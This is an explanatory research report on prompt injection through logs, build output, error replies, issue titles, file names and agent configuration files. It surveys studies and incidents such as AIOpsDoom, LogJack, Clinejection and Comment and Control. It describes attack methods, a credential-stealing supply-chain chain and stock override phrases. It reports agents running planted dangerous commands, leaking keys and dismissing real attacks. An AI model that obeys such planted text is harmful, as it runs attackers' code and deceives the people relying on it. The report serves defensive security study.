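# Can Structured Machine Signals Smuggle Instructions into AI Agents?

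## What is a structured machine signal, and why do agents trust it?

A structured machine signal is machine output in a set format that an AI agent reads as a report on a system's state. Examples include a log line, a file name in a directory listing, a field in a web service's reply, and the exit code a program returns when it stops (by convention, zero for success and any other number for failure). An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, connected to software tools that let it run commands, edit files or send email.

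Engineers designed most of these signals for other engineers and programs, long before agents existed. People normally take "build failed" in a log as a fact about the build, and agents mostly do the same. But outsiders often supply part of a signal's contents. For example, a stranger who contributes a file to a software project chooses the file's name, which then appears in the project's logs. The security question is whether someone who can shape such signals can also shape what the agent does, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of signal.

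### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent works. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt, which is a text containing the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by an integer. The model produces more tokens, which software converts back into text. This text is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool call, which may take hundreds of calls.

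Bolin's example is a user who wants a diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to visitors. The model requests a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command and appends a small record to the conversation, with a type, an identifier for the call and a field named "output". The record has a fixed layout, but the output field holds whatever people wrote in the README. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so the model receives the tool result again at every later step until the harness condenses the conversation to save space.

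An exit code, a log line and an instruction from the user therefore all reach the model in the same way. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that a template joins all the messages into one token sequence, with special markers to show where the user's request ends and a tool's output begins. Those markers are the only separation, and the model processes "exit code 1" and "please fix the build" with the same machinery, as parts of one list of integers.

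Developers do rank the stretches of text. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, system messages outrank developers' messages, which outrank users' messages. Tool outputs and quoted JSON rank last, with "no authority", so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. OpenAI trains models on tasks that reward following this ranking, and reports that the training makes them more robust to attacks planted in tool outputs. But the model has only learned a tendency to follow the ranking, and no component of the system stops a low-ranked sentence from changing the next action.

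### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, text in the data a model reads makes the model depart from its assigned task. The name dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the CV for interview.

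David C thinks prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Schneier on Security's 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares this to the telephone network of the 1960s, when people could get free calls with a 2,600-hertz whistle because control tones and voices shared a line. AT&T solved that by moving the control signals to a separate channel, but nobody has managed the equivalent for language models.

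Agents can't ignore every instruction in a tool's output, because following some of them is part of the job. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, gives the example of a service that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores the request cannot finish the task. OpenAI likewise expects its coding models to act on guidance in a project's README.

An attack also doesn't have to look like an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests pairs of professional emails that differ in a single clause, which changes whether an action is appropriate in that context. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier built to detect injections, scored 0.59 at telling the paired emails apart, where guessing scores 0.5. Defining prompt injection as "commands hidden in data" would exclude these cases, which is a good reason to define it by its effect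 on the task.

### Why agents trust what tools return

Here, an agent trusts a signal when it acts on the signal without checking it. Some of this trust is deliberate. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should treat any instructions inside the output as information rather than as commands. This is sensible, since an agent that rechecked every compiler result would get little done. But an attacker who can make a tool report something false may not need the agent to follow any instructions. If the tool falsely reports that a build is broken, the agent will try to repair it.

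*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models trust tool results. The study gave 14 models a web search tool, a second model that summarised documents, and a code executor, then corrupted the part of each result relevant to the answer. When the errors were plausible, the models carried the false content into their final answers in 68.0% of search cases, 40.1% of summary cases and 35.5% of code cases.

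The code executor comes closest to a machine signal. Yang and colleagues gave models 300 arithmetic problems and replaced each number in the executor's output with a wrong one, off by a factor of up to two and sometimes with the sign reversed. Even on problems they could solve without a tool, the models gave the false number 33.5% of the time. They also adopted the number far more often when it came as a tool result than when the user supplied the same output. Some reasoning traces contain the correct value, but the model then answers with the false one. Adoption on the code task ranged from about 5% to 60% across models, though, so this tendency is not a fixed property of language models.

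Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, gives some reason to doubt that models trust tool results because of their format. Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a named item and planted a false code in the conversation. The model adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials when it came in a tool result, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. It never did so when the code appeared in one of its own earlier messages. Bronder then announced two records in advance, one a tool result and one plain text in the user's message, and told the model to inspect both. Under this setup, plain text produced the false answer in 60 of 60 trials and the tool result in 57 of 60. One reading is that the model relies on whatever the prompt presents as a source to consult, and tool results are usually presented that way. In a separate run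 with an independent checking tool available, the model used the tool every time and gave no false answers. These results come from one model on one artificial task, so they are weak support for any general theory.

Scale alone may not be enough to stop models from trusting faulty tool output. Larger models in Yang and colleagues' tests generally adopted fewer errors, but not with every tool, and four frontier models still accepted about half of the corrupted search results. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the opposite trend with a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. Stronger language models deferred to this tool more completely, even where they had better alternatives of their own.

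### Three senses of "structured"

The word "structured" makes a signal sound safer than it may be, because people use it for three different properties.

**Formatted** output follows a layout. JSON, a common text format, puts named fields inside braces and text inside quotation marks, but it doesn't restrict what the text says. A JSON field called "message" can hold any string, which makes it a free-text field.

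The layout can even help an attacker by providing something to imitate. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, consider an email that reaches an agent as a JSON object. The mail service fills in the sender, and the sender writes the body. Choi and colleagues put punctuation into the body that resembles the end of one email and the start of another, with a forged sender. An ordinary parser still reads all of this as body text, because the mail tool has marked those characters as plain text (usually with a backslash before each quotation mark), but language models often read it as a second email. Across six models, this kind of attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts on JSON data. The forged email need not contain a command, because the agent can continue with the user's task and get the facts wrong.

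**Typed** output holds values of a known kind, such as a date, a whole number or a yes/no value. Programmers also count "string" as a type, but a string can hold any text, so a typed field in the security sense is one limited to a known set of values. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) builds a defence on this idea. The model that reads untrusted text may pass true/false values, which cannot hold a sentence, and certain other restricted types to the model that chooses actions, but not free text.

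**Finite** output comes from a short list, such as pass, fail and timeout, so a designer can write out every value in advance and decide what the agent should do with each. Fixed-size numbers are technically finite too, but a 64-bit integer has about 18 billion billion possible values, which is too many to list this way and enough to encode eight characters of text.

Only data types and short lists of allowed values limit what an attacker can say, and only if software enforces them before the model sees the value. A field documented as a number can still contain any text if no software checks it.

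### An example: the build report

Suppose an open-source project accepts code from strangers. Each proposed change goes to a build server, which compiles the code and runs the tests. The server then sends a four-field report to an agent that repairs failing builds. The attacker is an outside contributor, and the build server and its tools are not compromised.

| Field | Example | Who writes the value | What the contributor can do |
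|---|---|---|---|
| Status | fail | The build server, from an exit code | Make the build pass or fail |
| Error code | E104 | The compiler, from its own fixed list | Choose which listed error occurs, by making that mistake |
| File name | parser_test.c | Whoever created the file | Choose almost any string that the file system permits |
| Log excerpt | The lines around the error | The compiler and the tests, which often repeat text from the code | Insert text, through quoted source lines or printed messages |

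*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) makes the same distinction for cloud logs. The cloud provider generates some fields. The client supplies others, such as the names of stored objects and the label a client program uses to identify itself, and the provider records these word for word, as a log is meant to. An attacker's text can therefore appear unchanged in a record that the provider produced.

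The server writes the values in the top two rows of the table, but a contributor can still influence them. A contributor cannot write a sentence into the status field, but the status depends on the contributor's code, and a test script can return any exit code its author chooses. Sorting fields by who writes them will therefore find the places where planted text can enter, but not every field that an outsider can influence.

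### Integrity, and a unit for counting influence

Security engineers distinguish secrecy, which concerns what gets out (such as a leaked password), from integrity, which concerns what gets in and changes behaviour. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, want to protect both once an agent has read untrusted input. One attack can damage both. If a planted log line leads the agent to email a password to a stranger, integrity fails when the line changes the agent's behaviour, and secrecy fails when the agent sends the password. The question about structured signals concerns integrity.

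This kind of influence can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally available options. A contributor who can decide whether the build passes or fails has one bit. A contributor who can choose among eight error codes has three, because three two-way choices pick out one item in eight. A file name on a typical Linux system can be 255 bytes long, or roughly two thousand bits, which is plenty for a paragraph of instructions.

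That gap suggests two claims to test. The first is that attacker-written words can reach an agent through fields like the file name and the log excerpt, and change what it does. The second, less obvious claim is that an attacker can steer the agent using only the status and the error code, even when no attacker-written words get through.

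## Can text planted in logs and build output steer an agent?

Text planted in logs and build output can steer an agent in many tests, and the attacker often needs only the access that any website visitor has. The wording matters a great deal, because models now tend to ignore explicit commands in logs, but many act on a line that looks like a diagnosis of the fault they are investigating.

### From a failed request to a harmful repair

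Software keeps records of its own operation, which engineers call telemetry. Telemetry includes logs of individual events, metrics such as the number of errors per minute, and traces, which follow a single request through the parts of a system. Some companies now have agents read these records, work out why a service is failing, and propose or carry out a repair. The industry calls this AIOps, short for AI for IT operations.

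Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, describe how an outsider can get text into those records, which they call telemetry injection. Their attack tool, AIOpsDoom, starts with no knowledge of the target's internals and uses only its public pages. One of their test targets is a small social network, where the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker asks the site to follow a user who doesn't exist. In place of a username, the request contains a sentence that blames the site's errors on its web server and recommends a repair.
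2. The request fails, and the application writes an error to its log. The error message quotes the "username".
3. The tool sends many more faulty requests, for example for pages that don't exist. These errors set off an alert, which wakes the agent. (In the main experiments, the threshold was 100 errors within a minute.)
4. The agent looks at several metrics and then, at its fifth step, opens the web server's log and reads the planted sentence along with everything else.
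5. The agent gives the attacker's explanation as the root cause and recommends the attacker's repair, which is to install software from a source that the attacker has chosen.

The log entry in step 2 is genuine, since someone did make that request and it failed. Only the diagnosis inside the quotation is false, so checking the log for tampering would find nothing wrong.

Error messages suit this attack because recording the input that caused a failure is good engineering practice. The attacker doesn't have to know which inputs reach the log, because AIOpsDoom puts its text into every part of a request that it can safely alter, including the web address, the form fields and the line that identifies the browser. On the social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the planted text.

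In the same example, the agent made the false story more convincing by looking up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and citing it in the diagnosis. A human reviewer would then see a harmful recommendation backed by a correct detail about the company's system.

### Why a false diagnosis works where an open command fails

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on 36 configurations, combining three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were installing software from the attacker's source, returning a program to an older version with a known security hole, and weakening a security setting. They ran each configuration five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials.

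A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, even if it didn't carry it out. Another language model judged whether the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample. The agents also ran on models that are now old, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1.

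The researchers then replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, each followed by the same harmful repair. They tested the phrases on the social network with GPT-4o and the simpler agent design, a combination on which the original attack had worked especially well. None of the phrases worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in about 54% of the runs and ignored it in most of the others.

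The agent's task helps explain the difference. Developers train models to notice open commands that would pull them away from their task, but a false diagnosis looks like a way to complete it. AIOpsDoom's text gives a cause that fits the errors under investigation and a repair that would fit that cause. The attacker can make the cause fit because the attacker's own requests produced the errors. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to find shortcuts to whatever their designers reward, except that here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

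That account is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it cleanly. Several of the ten phrases come from attempts to talk chatbots out of their safety rules, and one asks for a villain's speech in a role-playing game. Requests like these would look odd in a server log whatever they asked for. The zero therefore shows that stock phrases fail, but not whether a command written to suit a log would succeed.

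Attacks succeeded least often against the hotel-booking application, at 82%, compared with 92% for an online shop and 97% for the social network. (A separate tally of failed runs in the same paper implies 78% for the hotel site.) An attacker could plant text only in the hotel application's traces, which recorded just the web addresses of requests. Web addresses can't contain spaces and certain other characters, so software replaces them with codes made of a percent sign and two more characters. This URL encoding garbled the planted sentence so much that the agent sometimes disregarded it. But the encoding wasn't designed as a defence, most attempts succeeded despite it, and an attacker can retry after a failure.

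The shop's failures had a different cause. The agent sometimes never opened a record containing the planted text, because the shop produced so many other records that outsiders couldn't influence.

The attacker also does not always have to trigger an alert. In a smaller test with the newer model and the more elaborate agent design, agents inspected the three applications without any alert or fault report, and the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

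### Running the planted command and being influenced by it

Carrying out a harmful repair is more serious than proposing one, so in *LogJack*, Shah (2026) measured which commands agents try to run. Shah wrote 32 attack texts and placed them in application logs, error reports, build output and audit records on Amazon's cloud service, along with ten harmless texts for comparison. Eight models investigated the records on 9 and 10 April 2026, with five trials per attack text, or 160 attack trials per model. The agents had tools for running any command, but the test software intercepted the commands before they could do damage.

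In the main condition, the agent's instructions said that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The table gives the results.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command after a harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
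| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Many of these texts do contain commands, which helps answer the question the AIOpsDoom comparison left open. A command can work if it looks like something an engineer would have written in a log or build output. GPT-4o resisted a text with an obvious override marker in all five trials, but it ran the command in all five trials of another text, which presented the command as the fix required by a company procedure with an invented number. Devstral, a model from the French company Mistral, justified running a planted command by saying that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

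Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but in 31 of its 160 trials it ran other dangerous commands, which were repairs or investigations it had devised itself after reading the planted text. It also flagged 115 of the 160 trials as containing an injection, so noticing attacks did not always keep it from doing something risky. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one planted command as suspicious and removed the web address to which the command would have sent data. It then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system but would not count as an exact match.

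Some agents run dangerous commands without any attacker, so the second column of figures should be compared with the results for the harmless texts. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands in its 50 harmless trials, which suggests that the planted text prompted the 31 commands. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18% of harmless trials, slightly more than its 15.6% under attack. There is no sign that the attacks raised Opus's overall rate of dangerous commands, although it ran the planted command itself in 8.8% of trials.

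Llama's 44% shows a more basic problem. Some of the harmless texts describe the steps engineers took to resolve past incidents, and an agent that treats every command in a log as an instruction will repeat those steps.

In Shah's tests, adding a short instruction to report findings and not execute any fixes made a large difference. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, but no other model exceeded 2%, and the agents stopped running dangerous commands after harmless texts. This is an easy and effective precaution for an agent whose job is only to investigate. It doesn't help an agent whose job is to make repairs, and the false diagnosis can still appear in the report, where a person may act on it.

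Shah's figures depend on how the tests were set up. Shah wrote all the attack texts by hand and sorted commands into dangerous and safe with unvalidated pattern-matching rules, so some of the "dangerous" commands may have been harmless. The test software also ended each trial at the first dangerous command, so it would have missed a planted command that came later. Many working agents have more restricted tools than the ones tested, so Shah treats the results as an upper limit on the harm for those agents.

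The choice of model matters at least as much. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) planted text in tickets, alerts and logs for agents that manage computer networks. The agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack trials. But the three models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the large models that a company would probably use for such work today.

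### Guardrails that missed the planted text

Cloud companies sell guardrails, which are filters that scan text for injections before or after a model reads it. Shah ran several on the 32 attack texts. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one, the text with the most obvious override marker. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from the company ProtectAI caught one and also raised a false alarm on a harmless text. Amazon's guardrail did not inspect tool results.

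Yet Shah reports that the guardrails detected the same attacks once the surrounding log format was removed. The words themselves weren't disguised or encoded. Shah argues that makers train these filters on blunt attacks, and that timestamps, service names and error codes make the whole passage look like ordinary operational text. This seems likely, but Shah gives no detection counts for the versions without the log format, so it's hard to say how complete the contrast was.

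AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses evaded filters about as well. Pasquini and colleagues ran three detectors on every line that reached the agent. Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted lines, and DataSentinel, a research detector, flagged 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm. The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, masks whatever outsiders wrote instead of trying to recognise attacks.

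### Error reports and failing tests in coding agents

Coding agents also read error reports. In June 2026 the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack through Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from websites and apps. Anyone can send Sentry a false report, because the only key required is published in the website's source code. According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, the connector that passes Sentry's reports to agents presents them as trusted system output. When a developer asked for help with an error, commercial agents including Claude Code and Cursor mistook the planted "resolution steps" for Sentry's advice and ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that they did so even when told to ignore such content.

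The location of planted text can matter more than its content. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to repair a failed test in a small to-do-list application. The attacker controls the application's server and writes its error replies, much more power than a website visitor has. The researchers put the same malicious text in three places: a debugging document, a log, and the error the server returned when the agent ran the test. The agent's instructions directed it to the right place each time, so it always saw the text.

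| Location of the same text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Live error reply | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure comes from 45 trials. A live error may have so much effect because it responds directly to something the agent has just done and blocks the agent from finishing its task. The middle row is the better guide to what an outsider could achieve by planting text in a log. The bottom row applies to attackers who have already taken over a component, such as a test server, or who legitimately run one.

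The live-error attack succeeded less often against commercial agents than against the research agent that Fu and colleagues used for most of their trials, but across ten harmful actions it still succeeded in 61.3% of trials against OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. Both products refused to change file permissions or add a login key when the text spelled out the command. When the researchers rewrote those two requests, and a third for details of the machine's user accounts, as higher-level repair advice, the success rates rose to between 33% and 73%. Part of the earlier resistance had therefore depended on the wording rather than the action.

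Fu and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the agents' instructions. With a general caution that error messages may be unsafe, the attack still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy listing forbidden kinds of action cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate tasks. Shah's instruction not to execute fixes avoided that problem only because the agents in Shah's test had no repairs to make.

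### Changing a security verdict

An attacker may want an agent to do nothing. Security teams use language models to sort alerts, and the logs behind those alerts record what intruders typed. An intruder can therefore use a single request to attack a server and plant instructions for the model that will review the attack.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this in May 2026 on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They generated 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs for each condition and planted text in one attacker-controlled field of every malicious log. The text was one of four types: open commands to ignore previous instructions, false claims to be someone in authority, such as a security administrator, imitations of the log's structure, and commands made to look like encoded data. The model had to label each log as malicious or not, summarise it, or recommend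 a response.

Open commands never changed a label, but false claims of authority did in 68% of cases when the prompt included no defence. Fake encoded data failed on every task. This is a useful control because it shows that the model could recognise these attacks when the planted text did not influence it.

Summaries were the weakest point. Text imitating the log's structure, such as a false end-of-log marker followed by a verdict that the activity was harmless, corrupted 96% of them. Nearly all the corrupted summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than explicitly labelling it benign, so software that checks only for a wrong label would have missed them.

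The strongest defence tested restricted the model's answer to a fixed list of labels or prewritten sentences. It cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but that average includes two types of planted text that rarely or never worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. On the labelling task, false authority still changed 33% of the verdicts. The defence stopped the model from writing anything misleading in its own words, but the attacker could still influence which item it picked.

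Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran a similar test in November 2026 on newer Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, in a simulated company network. Fixed instruction-like phrases had almost no effect, causing flash-lite to dismiss one attack and Gemini 4 to dismiss none. Canale then had another model play an attacker that could write new text, see whether the reviewing model dismissed the alert, and try again.

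This attacker succeeded on 22% of flash-lite's remaining cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4 it succeeded on 17% at the first attempt, and three more attempts didn't raise that figure. The successful texts were cover stories, not instructions. Examples include a justification with a ticket number and a program whose command line resembled a routine health check. Both models had been instructed to treat every field as data, but this doesn't protect against false statements, because a model can treat a statement as data and still be misled by it.

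These percentages come from only 27 cases for flash-lite and 24 for Gemini 4. Canale excluded the attacks that each model dismissed even without planted text, which were 19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4. A real intruder would also rarely learn whether a model had dismissed an alert.

Canale also tested a complete system in which a fixed rule sends the riskiest alerts to human analysts regardless of the model's output. The adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted in that system. Gemini 4 dismissed the targeted alert in two of them, but each of those two attacks had also set off another alert that the attacker's text could not reach.

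## Can file names, titles and API fields steer an agent?

Short fields can steer an agent. In early 2026, a stranger apparently used the title of a bug report to start an attack that installed unrequested software on developers' machines. Researchers have also steered agents with web page titles. There is much less evidence on file names and branch names. Error messages can change what an agent does even when nobody has tampered with them.

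### Who can write a label

On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, outsiders can open an issue (a public bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Each has a short title and a longer body. A pull request also comes from a branch, a named line of changes. Whoever writes these names and titles can put nearly anything in them, even though people read them as labels.

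| Field | Who can write it | Room for text | When an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File or folder name | Anyone whose files enter the project | 255 bytes on a typical Linux system | When it lists a folder |
| Branch name | Anyone who proposes a change | Similar, but without spaces | When a workflow puts the name in a prompt, or the agent lists branches |
| Issue or pull-request title | Usually anyone with a GitHub account | 256 characters | As soon as the item opens, if an agent handles new items |
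| Web page title and description | Whoever controls the page | No fixed limit, though software may cut it short | When software previews a link |
| Tool result or error message | The tool's developer, and anyone whose input the tool repeats | Often no fixed limit | Straight after the call |

*Takedown* (2025), a security analysis of coding agents, identifies file and folder names as a channel for prompt injection. Three of the agents it examines always include a directory listing in the prompt, so a malicious name would reach the model before the agent opens any file. Other agents see the names when they call a listing tool. Third-party code can bring a malicious folder into an otherwise harmless project.

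Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how often a file name or branch name alone steers an agent. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compares coding tasks with text planted in the contents of source, data and documentation files, in the user's prompt, and in a tool's description. A sentence in a file name could probably steer an agent, since the model processes it like any other text, but it would also look odd in a listing. How much that oddness protects the agent appears to be unmeasured.

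### Clinejection: from an issue title to a published package

Cline is an open-source programming agent with millions of installs. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a second agent, running Claude, to respond to new GitHub issues. According to Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), the agent's workflow copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt, let anyone with a GitHub account start it, and gave Claude a tool for running shell commands.

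Khan, a security researcher, found that an issue title could make Claude run an attacker's code. According to the title, Claude needed to install a helper program before continuing with the issue. Khan's published example begins with "Tool error", which makes an outsider's text look like a status message. In a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the install command on every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were. Installing a package can run its setup script automatically, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code first.

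The issue-handling job could not change Cline's code. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases, and an attacker could use the cache to move from one job to the other:

1. The attacker's script fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which makes GitHub delete the older files.
2. The script puts altered files in their place.
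3. The nightly job, which starts at about 2 a.m. UTC, loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code.
4. That code copies the credentials for publishing Cline. The nightly credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without an answer, and published the details on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. This version, which stayed available for about eight hours, also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000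 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 4,000 downloads.

Summaries of the case disagree about the order of events. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That is the date of the package, but the theft almost certainly came earlier, because Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow on 9 February. Khan had also noticed nightly jobs failing between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested an altered cache.

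Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, dates the hostile title even earlier. Bargury used an AI tool to search public archives and recovered a deleted issue opened on 28 January UTC (the evening of 27 January on the US east coast). Its title was about 240 characters long and closely followed titles that Khan had tested in a public copy of the project. The account's owner closed the issue within minutes and changed the title to "user error". The most likely order is therefore a hostile title in late January, stolen credentials by early February, disclosure on 9 February and the unauthorised package on 17 February.

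The link between that title and the stolen token is still Bargury's inference. Khan calls the issue agent the most obvious route but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it, and Cline's statement explains the route but doesn't identify a GitHub issue. Cline does acknowledge the general risk, saying that giving a model shell access in this setting is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

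Bargury also found that the same account had shortly before used a branch name to attack a test project, which New Relic had set up for security researchers to attack. The project's workflow copied the branch name into a shell command, and the shell ran part of the name as code. This was ordinary command injection and did not depend on a language model. The case shows that an attack can fit in a branch name, but not whether an agent would follow instructions placed there.

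### Comment and Control

Instructions in titles have also worked against agents from the large AI companies. In April 2026 Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed a set of attacks called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists three affected agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

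ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's own article, describes the same flow in all three. The agent reads text from GitHub as part of its task, then uses tools based on that text. The attacker needs no outside server because GitHub carries both the instruction and the stolen credentials.

According to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, only one of the three attacks relied on a title. A pull-request title made Anthropic's tool post its own access key as a public comment. The Gemini attack used issue text and comments, and the Copilot attack used an issue body containing a comment that GitHub doesn't display. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* overstates the title's role by giving the impression that one planted title worked against all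 three agents. These were demonstrations, so they show that the attacks can work but not how often.

*Comment and Control* (May 2026), a paper that shares the name, generates such attacks automatically. One example opens with an ordinary bug report about a failed request, then adds hidden "diagnostic instructions" for the AI assistant. The same approach worked in the log attacks, where the planted text looked like help with the fault under investigation.

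Removing an agent's tools may not prevent this kind of attack. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, describes a second pattern in which a later script uses the agent's answer. An attacker who can influence the answer may then influence the script, even if the agent can only write text.

### The same text in a description and in a configuration file

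In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) measured attacks on GitHub agents under realistic conditions. Their software creates a temporary GitHub project, plants the attack, runs the real workflow, and checks what happened. They tried 11 attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times. For each combination, the attack either succeeded all five times or failed all five times.

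Isbarov and colleagues compared live results for 69 attack routes with the predictions of three simulated benchmarks. Fourteen routes worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best simulator, classified ten of them as safe, and the other two simulators missed all 14. The simulators had no equivalent of the credentials that a real build machine leaves on disk.

The comparison was between attacks in the body of a pull request or issue and attacks in a configuration file. None of them used a title, file name or branch name on its own. Coding agents look for a configuration file with a particular name, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, and treat its contents as standing instructions from the project's owner. In these workflows, the agent loaded that file from an outsider's proposed change before anyone had approved it.

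| Model | Attacks that worked from a body | Attacks that worked from a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

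The same instruction could succeed or fail depending on where it appeared. One instruction to reveal an access key worked against all three Gemini models when it came in GEMINI.md, but against none of them when it came in a pull-request body. Rewording didn't change this pattern on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where all ten paraphrases of each of two attacks worked from the configuration file and failed from the pull-request body.

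A file name can therefore influence an agent even if the name contains no instruction. A contributor who names a file "CLAUDE.md" can change how much authority the agent gives to the text inside. In one attack, the attacker wrote in the file that a separate team handled certain security checks. Claude, the reviewing agent, then did not report a flaw that it reported when the file was absent.

The zeros in the body column call for some caution, because five failures in five runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. When Isbarov and colleagues moved two of the Claude attacks to a Hugging Face workflow, the credential theft that had failed when placed in a GitHub body succeeded in all five runs.

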